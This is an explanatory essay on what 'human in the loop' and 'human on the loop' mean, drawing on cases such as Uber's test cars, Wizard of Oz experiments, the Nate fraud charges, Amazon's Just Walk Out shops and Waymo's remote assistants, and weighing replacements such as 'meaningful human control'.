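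Clear alarms that come early enough help people notice a problem sooner. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had installed cameras that alerted an operator and her supervisor if she looked away from the road for several seconds. It had also put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on. The computer now braked in an emergency even if it could only make the collision less severe, so the car no longer depended on the operator in the last second, although she could still intervene.

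Practice shortens the time supervisors need to understand a problem and decide what to do. Cowen and Williams recommend regular simulations of critical events for people who supervise weapons, because they get no practice during long periods of smooth operation. Uber added exercises in emergency manoeuvres and more instruction on what its system could not do. Such training has to continue for as long as the system works well, even though an organisation is most likely to consider it a waste of money during that time.

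Reversible actions help most, because they lengthen *T*. If an agent edits a file and the computer keeps the earlier version, the user can notice a mistake the next day and restore the earlier version. In its February study, Anthropic used AI to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and judged only 0.8% irreversible, or about 8,000 actions, such as emails to customers. A supervisor has to stop these before they happen but can correct the rest afterwards. An agent could ask for approval only for irreversible actions. The user would then see about one request per 125 actions, and would be more likely to read it than if the agent asked about every action.

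## When do systems called automatic depend on hidden human work?

Between April and October 1982, 67 people took turns at a terminal belonging to Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, and tried to deal with some email. None of them had used email before. They had no manual, menu or list of commands, only a sheet of tasks such as "get rid of any memo which is about morale". The software responded when it could interpret what someone typed. Otherwise, a hidden operator who could see a copy of the screen typed an equivalent command, and the software processed it as if the person at the terminal had typed it.

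A caseworker who approves refusal letters without reading them does less than the term "human in the loop" suggests, whereas people at the terminal could not have guessed how much Digital's operator did.

### The operator behind the screen

Anderson and Fort list the hidden operator as a separate meaning of "human in the loop" and date it to 1985, when Dennis Wixon and John Whiteside published a panel discussion of the experiment. Wixon, Whiteside and colleagues (1983) had already described the experiment briefly, and Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) had given a full account.

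The researchers wanted to adapt the software to beginners instead of training beginners to use it. They studied the log of each session and kept adding the forms of command people had used. A third of all commands required the software to recognize the three most common synonyms for each term. Fewer than one in 200 required it to accept "Mr." or "Mrs." before a name.

The first version could interpret 78 (7%) of the 1,070 commands that people typed during the study, and the last could interpret 816 (76%). This comparison slightly favors the last version, because the researchers had used many of those commands to improve it. It is fairer to test each version on people whose commands had not been used to improve it. On average, the software correctly interpreted 3% of the commands from people who used the first version and 80% from those who used the last.

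When the software rejected a command, nothing happened until the operator translated it or sent an error message, so she was in the loop by the working definition. When the software accepted a command, she was out of the loop, even if it misinterpreted the command. Wixon and colleagues wrote that without an operator, beginners could have done almost no useful work with the first version in an hour. The operator's part shrank as the software improved.

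*The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) traces the method to Alphonse Chapanis's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where researchers conceived it in 1975 and called it the "experimenter in the loop technique". The name "Wizard of Oz" apparently came later, from a seminar where someone asked what would happen if the subject saw the experimenter. Jeff Kelley, a doctoral student, compared it to Dorothy's discovery of the man behind the curtain.

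Designers use the method to test machines that nobody can build yet. At IBM, John Gould and colleagues studied a "listening typewriter" by having people dictate into a microphone while a typist in another room entered the words. The speaker could say "nuts" to erase the last word. This let the researchers learn how people would use such a machine long before speech recognition was good enough to run one.

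Using a hidden operator also saves programming. Green and Wei-Haas had ten teams of students design a home-banking service. A customer might type an amount as "$4.00" or "300", or write it in misspelled words, which a person can understand at once but a program has to anticipate. Most teams used the hidden-operator software. Two teams wrote their own programs, which took "an extraordinary amount of effort".

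The method involves deception. Digital's subjects signed a consent form and knew that they could leave and that an experimenter could watch their screen from another office, but they didn't know that somebody was also answering them. But the researchers told their readers exactly what the operator did, and their main result was how often the software could work without her. Kelley developed a calendar program in the same way, gradually withdrawing the operator until the program ran alone.

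### Four kinds of work

People behind a system that looks automatic may do the task themselves, correct the machine's errors, advise it, or label data to train it. One employee may do several of these in a day. The table compares these kinds of work by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Work | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Entering an order by hand | Nobody places the order |
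| Correcting errors | Checking a doubtful bill | The bill waits, or goes out with the error |
| Advising the machine | Telling a car whether a road is closed | The car waits, or decides for itself |
| Labelling data | Marking objects in a recording | The current decision goes ahead |

Someone who does the task is in the loop. Someone who corrects errors or gives advice is in the loop only if the system holds the result until they respond. Someone who labels data is out of the loop for the decision at hand, like the clerk who, in active learning, taught software to recognize blurred forms.

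Digital's operator did part of the task by interpreting the commands that the software couldn't. She did not label data for the software, and the researchers based their changes on the session logs rather than on her hurried decisions.

### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025), so the claims below about the company's conduct are allegations.

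Saniger told investors that nate's AI could choose the right size, fill in the billing and shipping details and confirm the order "without human intervention", apart from certain "edge cases". According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025), the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, known as "purchasing assistants", entered the orders by hand. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the AI could never complete purchases consistently. In autumn 2021, with the holiday season approaching, Saniger had engineers build bots to handle some of the orders, although he had told investors that nate did not use bots.

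Other accounts are less absolute. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has brought a parallel civil case. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that nate relied on contractors "in large part". Gizmodo cites an earlier press report that people handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021. The accounts may differ partly because of the bots, which could complete a purchase without the AI that nate advertised.

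In June 2022, a news article questioned nate's use of AI. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger then allegedly said that nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payments risk, data labelling, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and edge cases. On that account, people would mostly have taught the software and handled its exceptions. Only a person who completed an edge case, or whose check held up a payment, would have been in the loop by the working definition.

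If the prosecutors are right, people were in the loop for almost every purchase, and the misleading word in Saniger's statement was "only". An insurer's statement that a doctor reviews its denials may lead listeners to overestimate how much the doctor decides, whereas Nate's investors were apparently meant to underestimate how much the contractors did. The contractors' work also involved little control in the sense of judgement, because the customer had already decided what to buy and the contractors carried out the order.

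Investors had good reason to care whether people or software completed the purchases, because human labour adds a cost to every order. Suppose that a contractor needs three minutes for a purchase and the app handles 100,000 purchases a month. Doing them all by hand would take 5,000 hours. If software handled 95% of them, the rest would take 250 hours. If sales then grew tenfold, the company would need 50,000 hours of labour without the software and 2,500 with it. An investor will pay more for a stake in the company if she believes that software does most of the work. Saniger raised more than $40 million. Customers might have cared because the work included filling in their billing and shipping details.

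The prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees to keep the figure secret, sometimes saying it was a trade secret. Digital's researchers had published much the same figure for their mail system. *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, by the law firm White & Case, adds that the contractors were allegedly told to prioritize potential investors' test purchases so that they went through quickly.

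The charges concern what Saniger told investors, so a start-up that openly used contractors while developing its software would be in a different position. In January 2025, the restaurant-technology company Presto settled similar SEC allegations that it had failed to disclose that its "fully automated" product needed people to complete transactions. Presto settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid no penalty, according to White & Case, which represented it. Quinn Emanuel describes Saniger's case as the first of its kind to proceed towards trial instead of settling. The court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026.

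### Amazon's shops without tills

In shops that use Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave. Cameras and shelf sensors record what they took, and Amazon charges them afterwards. In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, while Amazon's internal target was 50. It said that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system.

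Amazon disputed this account of how many reviewers there were and what they did. It said they mainly labelled shopping data to improve the system, and checked purchases only in the small minority of visits where the software could not determine with confidence what someone had taken. It also denied that they watched live video to produce receipts.

The two accounts are hard to compare because the same review can either correct a bill or provide training data. A reviewer might watch a recording and mark that a customer put a yoghurt back on the shelf. If the customer won't be billed until she answers, she is correcting an error and is in the loop for that sale. If the customer has already paid the right amount, she is labelling an example for training, and her work doesn't affect the sale. A figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could include both kinds of work, so it doesn't show that people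 determined 70% of the bills.

Amazon's reply doesn't settle the question either. The company gave no figure for the "small minority", which could mean 2% of visits or 20%. It may also have been describing the system in 2024, after two more years of training, while the reported figure was for 2022.

Even on Amazon's account, though, the shops needed workers whom customers never saw. A supermarket that replaces a cashier with cameras saves her wages but has to pay people to review the recordings. If the reported figures were right, Amazon was paying for 14 times as many reviews as it had aimed for. Customers could still get accurate bills, arguably more accurate because somebody had checked them, but they could not tell from the absence of tills how much labour the shop still used.

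### Remote help for driverless taxis

*Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, a retrospective on the hidden-operator method, describes a supposedly automated pizza-delivery truck whose driver was hiding in a box over the passenger seat. Companies also employ people to help driverless taxis, but these people work remotely.

Waymo is the largest American operator. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that these remote staff provide guidance when a car requests it, but that the car remains in charge of the driving. Some of the staff work in the Philippines. For example, a car might request help to determine whether a lane is closed, and a person looking through its cameras might answer or suggest a way round. Waymo says the car can reject the suggestion. Anderson and Fort, in an example about self-driving cars in general, describe remote assistants whose suggestions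 the car implements directly, which would give the assistants considerably more influence over the driving.

Such an adviser is in the loop for a decision if the car stays where it is until she answers, even though she never touches the steering. The car doesn't need her if it works out an answer by itself after a few seconds.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many Waymo cars waiting for human help. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they passed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the outage. But they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the road until somebody could answer. Waymo acknowledged that the delays had added to congestion.

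In a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, Waymo said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, so the assistants can't be secretly driving all of them. The ratio is much weaker evidence of how often the cars ask for help. If an average request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour, or nearly three for every car.

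Companies have rarely said how often their cars receive remote assistance. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Waymo's former rival Cruise, said that its cars received it 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. Markey asked Waymo, Tesla and several other companies for their figures, and in 2026 he reported that none would provide one. Tesla told him that its staff could, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at low speed, in which case they would be doing the driving themselves.

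A company may have a fair reason to hesitate, because a raw count of requests can be misleading. Vogt said that Cruise's cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it, and some would presumably have managed without it. A more useful figure would be the share of requests in which the car stays stopped until someone answers. A city could use it to estimate how many cars would block its streets in the next power cut.

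## Can the terms be made exact, or should they be replaced?

Baum and Laux define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by whether the system would have produced its result without the person, rather than by where she stands in relation to a loop. A remote assistant is in the loop if a driverless taxi stands still until she answers, and on the loop if the taxi makes the decision itself after a few seconds.

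### A gate or a switch

Their definitions apply to a person and a decision process, which can be anything that produces a decision, score, recommendation or action.

- A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. She is a gate.
- A person is *on the loop* if the process produces its output by default, but she can step in to prevent or change that output, or the process itself. She is a switch.

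"By default" means what the process does when nobody outside it intervenes. The word "effective" is included because software may draft a letter that has no effect until somebody signs it. The caseworker is therefore a gate under the approval rule and a switch under the veto rule. These rules are levels 5 and 6 on the scale of automation, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, because under the veto rule the person is no longer a necessary cause of the output.

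A person on the loop can still be necessary to a particular result. If the caseworker vetoes a letter, that claimant's outcome depends on her, as it would under the approval rule. If she reads a letter and doesn't veto it, her reading has no effect on that letter, though it gave her a chance to stop the letter if it was wrong.

Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role into three kinds:

- *During operation*: the caseworker can stop a letter before it takes effect. She need not be quick. If the agency holds the week's letters until Friday and she reviews them that morning, this still counts.
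- *By later review*: an auditor reads last month's letters and has the software adjusted. This can improve future letters but comes too late for the ones that have gone out.
- *By limits set in advance*: a manager forbids the software to refuse claims from people in hospital, and revises the rule when she sees how it works.

The last kind looks a lot like ordinary design. Baum and Laux separate the two by whether someone can revisit the choice, for a particular use, while the system is in service. A limit that nobody can revise is part of the design. A commander who sends out a series of autonomous weapons and adjusts their limits after each mission is on the loop in this sense. If she has only one weapon and can't recall it, she has no later mission to adjust the limits for.

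This makes "on the loop" a broad term. An agency whose only oversight is an annual audit could correctly say it has a human on the loop, but only someone able to step in during operation could have kept a particular claimant from being wrongly refused. The definitions are exact only if the speaker specifies which kind of oversight she means.

They also don't cover how well the person does the job. A routine signature still puts her in the loop if the process requires it, so an insurer's doctors who must sign denials are in the loop even if they never open the files. Baum and Laux accept this and treat human oversight as a separate standard. An overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the process consciously, and to intervene where necessary to reduce the risks "substantially". They don't say how much is substantial, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed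 measure of "safe enough".

Baum and Laux also hold that approving decisions is never in itself oversight, because the approver is part of the process and an overseer stands outside it. The caseworker may do both jobs, but she would then be supervising work she helps to produce. They suggest that if the agency can't spare a second person to watch individual decisions, someone independent should at least examine patterns across many decisions. The system could also show the caseworker where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

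A person's position in or on the loop also does not show whether her judgement is her own. A judge who receives a risk score before sentencing can still reason from the case and the law, and could have reached the same view without the score. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display could not have reached her view without it, because the display supplies part of what she perceives. Both are in the loop, but Baum and Laux call the judge's relation to the machine "complementary" and the surgeon's "hybrid", and add that the difference is one of degree. A clinician who has worked with a hospital's early-warning system for years may have learned to judge danger by the same signs as the system, so she may miss the same patients it does, even though she can overrule it at any time.

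The definition of a gate is hard to apply in two simple cases. If the agency lets either of two caseworkers approve a letter, neither is necessary, because the other could approve it. Read literally, the definition puts neither in the loop, even though no letter can go out unless one of them acts. It seems best to apply the definition to the pair. The second case is difficult because waiting can do harm. If a hospital can't begin a treatment until an insurer's doctor approves it, the doctor is a gate for approvals, but if he does nothing, the patient goes untreated, just as if he had refused.

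### Choosing the loop

The hospital case shows that the answer depends on which decision one asks about. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it when something is in the way. If the process includes steering or the decision to turn the system on and off, the driver is in the loop. The same driver in the same car is on the loop if the process is only managing speed and distance, which the car does by default while the driver watches.

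Baum and Laux don't dispute this. In their example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route around traffic, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, which she can override. The braking happens too fast for her to interrupt, but if she can adjust its sensitivity, she is on the loop for that too, because she sets its limits in advance.

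The definitions therefore give one answer once somebody has chosen the process to apply them to. This can help two people who disagree about cruise control discover that they are talking about different decisions. But a speaker can still pick the decision that sounds best. A carmaker could truthfully say that the driver is in the loop and mean only that she pressed the button. A sceptic would do better to start from the possible harm and work back to the decision that matters, which for a pedestrian is whether the car brakes for her.

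Military examples are harder to classify because they involve so many decisions. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, and Frank Kendall, then its civilian head, said the pilot would be "calling plays" for them. DiNapoli is tempted to place this pilot on the loop, since a football coach who calls a play is not in the loop. He cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers a person out of the loop if they give only the initial order. He also cites James Baker, who argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine.

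With the gate and switch definitions, we can describe the pilot's position without choosing among the three. She is in the loop for the choice of play, on the loop for any manoeuvre she can cancel, and out of the loop for a shot she can't stop. But this works only while the aircraft keep to the play. DiNapoli asks what happens if one of them breaks off to deal with a threat to the pilot. As AI systems become more general, it will be harder to list beforehand the decisions they may face, and we can't apply the definitions without such a list.

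According to DiNapoli, Joseph Chapa imagined a swarm of autonomous drones carrying out a plan like the one General Norman Schwarzkopf explained in his well-known briefing on the 1991 Gulf War. Chapa argued that one could describe such an operation as having a human in, on or out of the loop. Suppose a commander orders 50 drones to destroy the radars in a valley. She is in the loop for the operation as a whole, because no attack happens without her order. She is on the loop as it continues, because she can recall the swarm, and out of the loop for each radar, because she learns which one a drone has attacked only afterwards. All three descriptions are true, so a press officer could use any of them.

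Merat and colleagues avoided part of this problem by defining the terms only for driving. As Fröhlich and colleagues summarize the definitions, a driver is in the loop if she physically controls the car and monitors the situation, and on the loop if she monitors it without physical control. She is out of the loop if she has neither control nor awareness, or if she is in physical control "but not monitoring the driving situation", in the wording that Anderson and Fort quote. In both cases she is not monitoring, so whether she is out of the loop depends only on monitoring.

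The table compares this with the gate and switch definitions, taking the process to be the steering of the car.

| Driver | Merat and colleagues | Gate or switch |
|---|---|---|
| Steers and watches the road | In the loop | In the loop |
| Steers while daydreaming | Out of the loop | In the loop |
| Watches while the car steers, and can take over | On the loop | On the loop |
| Looks at her phone while the car steers, and could take over | Out of the loop | On the loop |

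Uber's operator in Tempe is in the bottom row for the seconds when she was looking down. A lawyer asking whether she had the power to prevent the crash needs the right-hand column, while a researcher asking whether she was likely to do so needs the middle one. The two sets of definitions use the same words for different things, and neither set is mistaken.

The definitions for driving are also harder to apply. An investigator can usually tell from a system's rules whether a person had to approve its actions or could only stop them, but applying the driving definitions means measuring attention, which can change from one second to the next. Anderson and Fort complain that the definitions extend monitoring to both the automated system and the car's surroundings, and allow positions with no sharp boundaries between them. Even specialists can misstate the definitions, as when Fröhlich and colleagues'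 summary of "out of the loop" includes drivers in physical control "with monitoring", which would put an attentive driver both in the loop and out of it.

### Do the objections refute the terms?

DiNapoli gives four reasons for the Defense Department to abandon the phrases, one of which is that it is hard to choose which loop they refer to. Speakers can mostly solve this problem by naming the decision they mean, so it is mainly an objection to careless use. The objection still has some merit for general-purpose systems whose decisions nobody can list.

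He also objects that the phrases set no standard for what the person contributes: "it matters not whether that human is awake or asleep at the switch". That isn't quite right under the strict definitions, because a system that needs a person's approval does nothing while that person sleeps, whereas a system that acts unless a person stops it carries on. His other example is better. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop as fully as someone who studies each target. The objection is sound, but it shows only that the phrases are no use as a standard. "In the loop" can still accurately describe a person who does the job badly.

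DiNapoli also complains that the phrases draw attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system. He takes his example from *Humans in the Loop* (2023), an article by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed complacency, overconfidence and a failure to follow procedure, and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew were using, another station could take over the steering without the helm's agreement. This happened by accident, and the crew did not work out in time which station had control. In 2019 ProPublica reported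 that nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences.

The case is good evidence that organisations blame operators for design problems, but it is weaker evidence against the phrase, because the Navy could have blamed the crew the same way if nobody had ever spoken of a loop. People can use a term for the person at the controls without denying that others built those controls. However, someone who asks only whether there was a human in the loop will not go on to examine the touch screen.

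His remaining objection is that the phrases start with the machine and fit the person in afterwards, although war is a human activity. Providence makes the same argument, and would first define the human task and then ask where a machine could help. This is good advice for a designer, but it is less convincing as an argument about words, since neither source offers evidence that people who say "in the loop" design worse systems. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has tried reversing the phrase, speaking of computers in the loop and putting people at the centre. Wilson and colleagues reply that this still assumes there is a loop.

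In their Carnegie Council essay on the "myths" of the human on the loop, Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen make seven objections, four of them about what supervisors can manage. People get bored watching machines that seldom fail, many systems are too fast and complex to challenge, distance adds delays and hides information, and people who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. Experiments and accidents support much of this. But supervisors would have these problems whatever their role was called, and the essay raises the same objections to "meaningful human control" on the loop. The objections refute the promise that a person on the loop will keep a system safe, but not the statement that a person is on the loop.

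Leins and Kaspersen also object that nobody can interact meaningfully with a system's code, or with its sensors and data while it is running, and that no single person can understand the whole system. They ask too much of a supervisor. A passenger can stop an escalator without knowing how the motor works, and Stanislav Petrov, their own example of a successful human in the loop, rejected a warning without reading the computer's code, though he knew the equipment well. Their objections are stronger where the right response is more delicate than stopping the system.

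Leins and Kaspersen think people overlook the word "human". The humans who understand and have access to these systems are a narrow group with particular values, and they don't necessarily represent the people the systems affect. Defining "in" and "on" exactly doesn't help with this. A claimant whose benefits depend on an agency's software gets limited help from a human in the loop who works for the agency and is responsible for its budget. Wilson and colleagues observe that writers rarely apply "human in the loop" to the person a decision is about.

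### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues raise the most radical objection. They argue that remote control of a robot has a loop, but most deployed decision systems do not, because they have no return path. If they are right, "human in the loop", read strictly, does not describe these systems, however attentive the human is.

But the definitions of a gate and a switch do not mention a loop, so they would still distinguish the two caseworkers if the word were dropped. People also use many dead metaphors without harm, such as the "desktop" of a computer. If an agency worries that "loop" will mislead people, it can say whether it checks its refusals afterwards.

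The charge of "humanwashing" is more serious. Wilson and colleagues use the word, modeled on "greenwashing", for language that presents a system in the best possible light and leaves out uncomfortable facts. They mainly object that a company can imply safety by mentioning a human, without showing that the human has any effect. They cite a typical definition, under which the approach keeps human input in the process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They add that claims that such a human ensures oversight are so common online that AI-written search summaries now repeat them.

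They propose that a reader test such a claim by asking whether the human takes part in training the system or in its decisions. If she takes part in the decisions, the reader should ask what effect she is supposed to have and what evidence there is for it. If she has no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing. Under this test, the Polish labour offices would have had to explain what clerks who changed 0.58% of profiles were achieving, and they might have been able to.

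Dropping the phrase would not stop the practice, however. A company that now advertises a human in the loop could advertise "meaningful human control" tomorrow without changing what its employee does. Lawmakers have dealt with some misleading green claims by defining terms legally. In the EU, for instance, sellers may call food "organic" only if it meets a legal standard. A regulator could forbid companies to claim a human in the loop unless they say for which decisions and publish how often that person changes them. The charge of humanwashing therefore supports stricter rules for the phrase at least as well as it supports a ban.

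### Is "meaningful human control" any less vague?

DiNapoli would replace the terms with "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace that term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. They find broad agreement on it as an ideal, but no universally accepted definition and serious disagreement about practice. They think it works "more as a control philosophy than a specific, actionable theory".

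DiNapoli collects four proposals for what it requires, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Washington research institute CNAS, Article 36, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

| Proposal | What the person must know | Must she be able to intervene? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | The target area, in full, including changes since the attack was planned | Yes, by quickly suspending or aborting | Active thought and enough time to deliberate |
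| CNAS, 2015 | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Not stated | A tested weapon and trained operators |
| Article 36, 2016 | The outcome sought, the technology and the setting | Yes, in time | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and accountability |
| ICRC, 2017 | The weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Yes, under supervision | Predictability, and limits on tasks, targets, place and time |

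A commander who launches a well-tested weapon at lawful targets and can't call it back might meet CNAS's standard but would fail the other three. So two governments could both promise meaningful human control and mean incompatible things by it, as two speakers can when they say "on the loop".

DiNapoli thinks a duty to allow intervention is too strict, partly because states already use defensive weapons that would violate it. He considers control generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less of one kind calls for more of another. He compares this to a father who takes his own child and a neighbour's child to the edge of a busy road. The father trusts his own child to stop because he has spent years teaching her, but he stays within reach of the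 neighbour's child.

By this test, a supervisor can control a swarm without controlling each drone, provided she learns what the drones have done and can correct what they do next. DiNapoli compares her to someone making popcorn in a microwave, who can't control the kernels but can stop the oven if they start to burn. The comparison also shows the test's weakness, since some kernels have already burned by the time the oven stops. Similarly, a supervisor who stops the swarm after it has hit a school bus affects what it does next, but it is odd to say that she controlled the attack on the bus.

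The test also sets no threshold for "understand" or "shape", which is the same complaint DiNapoli makes about the loop. He holds that there is no meaningful control when an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and its developers don't understand how it produces its list, however carefully she words the request. But he thinks people can gain understanding through extensive testing, as Kepler knew how the planets moved before Newton explained why. He does not say how much testing is enough for a system whose inner workings remain obscure.

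If design and testing can count as control, the standard may also exclude very little. DiNapoli quotes an argument that when the C-RAM gun fires by itself at incoming rounds, the software engineers have "truly" made the targeting decision, because it fires according to their judgement. DiNapoli acknowledges that this resembles Baker's claim that a human is always in the loop. An advocate of stricter control would object that the engineers have never seen the battlefield.

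He defends the vagueness as a strength. The law of armed conflict already relies on phrases such as "all feasible precautions", and courts have long asked what a reasonable person would have done. These standards work, but judges have made the reasonable person more definite by applying the test to case after case in public. Few courts ever examine a military strike, and much of the evidence would be secret, so the standard might stay vague for much longer.

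His account of responsibility has a related problem. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat. If several men in the area are wearing blue hats, her order was too broad and she is mainly responsible. If the drone mistakes yellow for blue, the people who designed or tested it may be at fault. But the testers might have reported truthfully that the drone confuses the colours once in a thousand times, and the commander might have reasonably accepted that risk. Everyone then exercised the control that the test requires, but we can't use the test to decide who should answer for the attack on the man in the yellow hat.

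Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, have tried to give the idea firmer foundations. In their account, as Liu and Xu explain it, the mechanism behind an action must recognize and respond to reasons for and against it, and the person must own that mechanism. A weapon that would sink a warship while a ferry was evacuating its injured fails the first condition if it can't recognize the ferry as a reason to stop. That is a more definite criticism than "no human was in the loop", and it applies wherever the commander was. But someone still has to decide which reasons matter and how reliably the machine must respond to them.

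"Meaningful human control" is therefore at least as vague as the loop phrases, and much vaguer than "gate" and "switch". But it does cover human influence, which is what people usually want to know about. "Gate" and "switch" are more precise because they cover less.

### Rating participation and naming roles

Anderson and Fort want to drop the phrases from ethics because they combine two ideas that pull in opposite directions. If a person is a component, engineers have a reason to remove her when they can, while an overseer is someone they should keep. Anderson and Fort propose to rate how far people take part in the community that makes the technology. Their scale has three parts, each with a score from 1 to 3:

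- *Inclusion* runs from someone whom anyone could replace to someone around whose skills the others develop the technology.
- *Guidance* runs from someone whose use the system merely registers, through someone whose suggestions the developers adopt, to someone who designs complex parts of it.
- *Persistence* runs from a brief contribution to one that continues into other projects.

Anderson and Fort write the three scores in that order after the letters IGP. Online workers who label data for a few pence score between IGP111 and IGP113, and the algorithm's developers can reach IGP333. A safety operator who sits in a self-driving car with a red button scores IGP112 or IGP113. The European Commission's Expert Group might call her "in command" because she can shut the system off, but Anderson and Fort say she is not really in command, since she had no part in making the system.

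The scale shows how little say most of these people have in the systems they serve, which the phrases hide. But it doesn't measure control over a decision. A developer with the top score may be unable to stop a single letter. If the caseworker scores IGP112, she could keep that score even after the agency stopped asking for her approval and then took away her veto, because her standing among the people who make the software would be the same.

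Some of the scores are also strange. A labeller can earn the highest mark for persistence because other projects reuse her data, although she may have left long ago and not know about the reuse. Everyone on a team that designed an unlawful weapon together could score IGP333. Anderson and Fort say the scale does not directly address harmful projects, but they expect a broad enough rating to show how a project treats those it harms. They also care more about the reflection that goes into a rating than about the exact number.

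Crootof, Kaminski and Price suggest another way to be specific, by asking what the person is for. According to DiNapoli, they find nine roles that policymakers may have in mind when they require a human. For each role, the right-hand column of the table adds a question whose answer would show whether someone was performing it.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What one could ask |
|---|---|---|
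| Corrective | Find and correct errors and bias | What share of the errors does she correct? |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | How quickly can she do it? |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Are they the real reasons? |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of those affected | Can they speak to her? |
| Accountability | Take legal liability or blame | Did she have power over the result? |
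| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent other people and human values | Whom does she represent? |
| Friction | Slow the process down | How much time does she add? |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human | Does the job still exist? |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Do they get the help they need? |

This replacement is the most useful for checking a claim, because different roles call for different evidence. An agency that relies on a caseworker to correct errors has failed if she misses most of them. If her role is to let claimants speak to a person, she may do the job well even if she rarely changes a decision. A reviewer whose only role is to be accountable should worry that she is there to take the blame.

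Roles can conflict, though, since a person who slows the process down may be unwelcome in an emergency. An organisation can also say that someone has the most respectable role but give them only the resources for a lesser one. And knowing a person's role doesn't tell us their position in the process. Someone who corrects errors could approve each letter, veto some, or review them a month later, and a claimant would want to know which.

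DiNapoli uses the nine roles to argue against the term "loop", since a "warm body" would count as a human in the loop just as much as someone who corrects errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price keep the term. They define a human in the loop as someone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, a definition they say regulators often use implicitly. They call this definition narrow and misleading, because it includes some people whom others would place on the loop and obscures the many humans elsewhere in the system. They want regulators to govern the whole system of people and machines.

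### Keeping the phrases as shorthand

Even the critics allow some uses of the phrases. Anderson and Fort say they are not criticizing engineers' practical use of them in fields such as robotics and machine learning, although they find that use often inconsistent too. DiNapoli accepts that loops may help to describe isolated, well-defined cycles of decisions. In explaining his own three forms of control, he says that two roughly correspond to a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

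Fröhlich and colleagues, who study factories, would develop the idea further for some kinds of work. They think it can help designers where there are few loops and people intervene only occasionally, as when a worker checks die-cast parts or a coordinator manages a fleet of automated vehicles. They doubt it helps when people and robots work as a team, because it is hard to tell where one loop ends and another begins. They also point out that nobody has yet given a structured account of what makes something a loop.

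The phrases are short, and they mark a distinction that the proposed replacements do not. Meaningful human control, the participation scale and the nine roles can all leave open whether a letter goes out when the caseworker is ill. Engineers, managers and claimants need to know whether it does, and a team that has agreed on its definitions can tell them in a few words. The team must also say which decision it means. Without agreed definitions, the phrases could cause an accident, because Cowen and Williams place an operator who can stop the automation in the loop, while Human Rights Watch would place her on the loop.

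Outside such a team, a plain sentence is usually better than either term. "No refusal goes out until a caseworker approves it, but the software makes payments by itself" takes a few seconds longer to say than "there is a human in the loop", but a claimant can understand it without a glossary and can disprove it if it is false.
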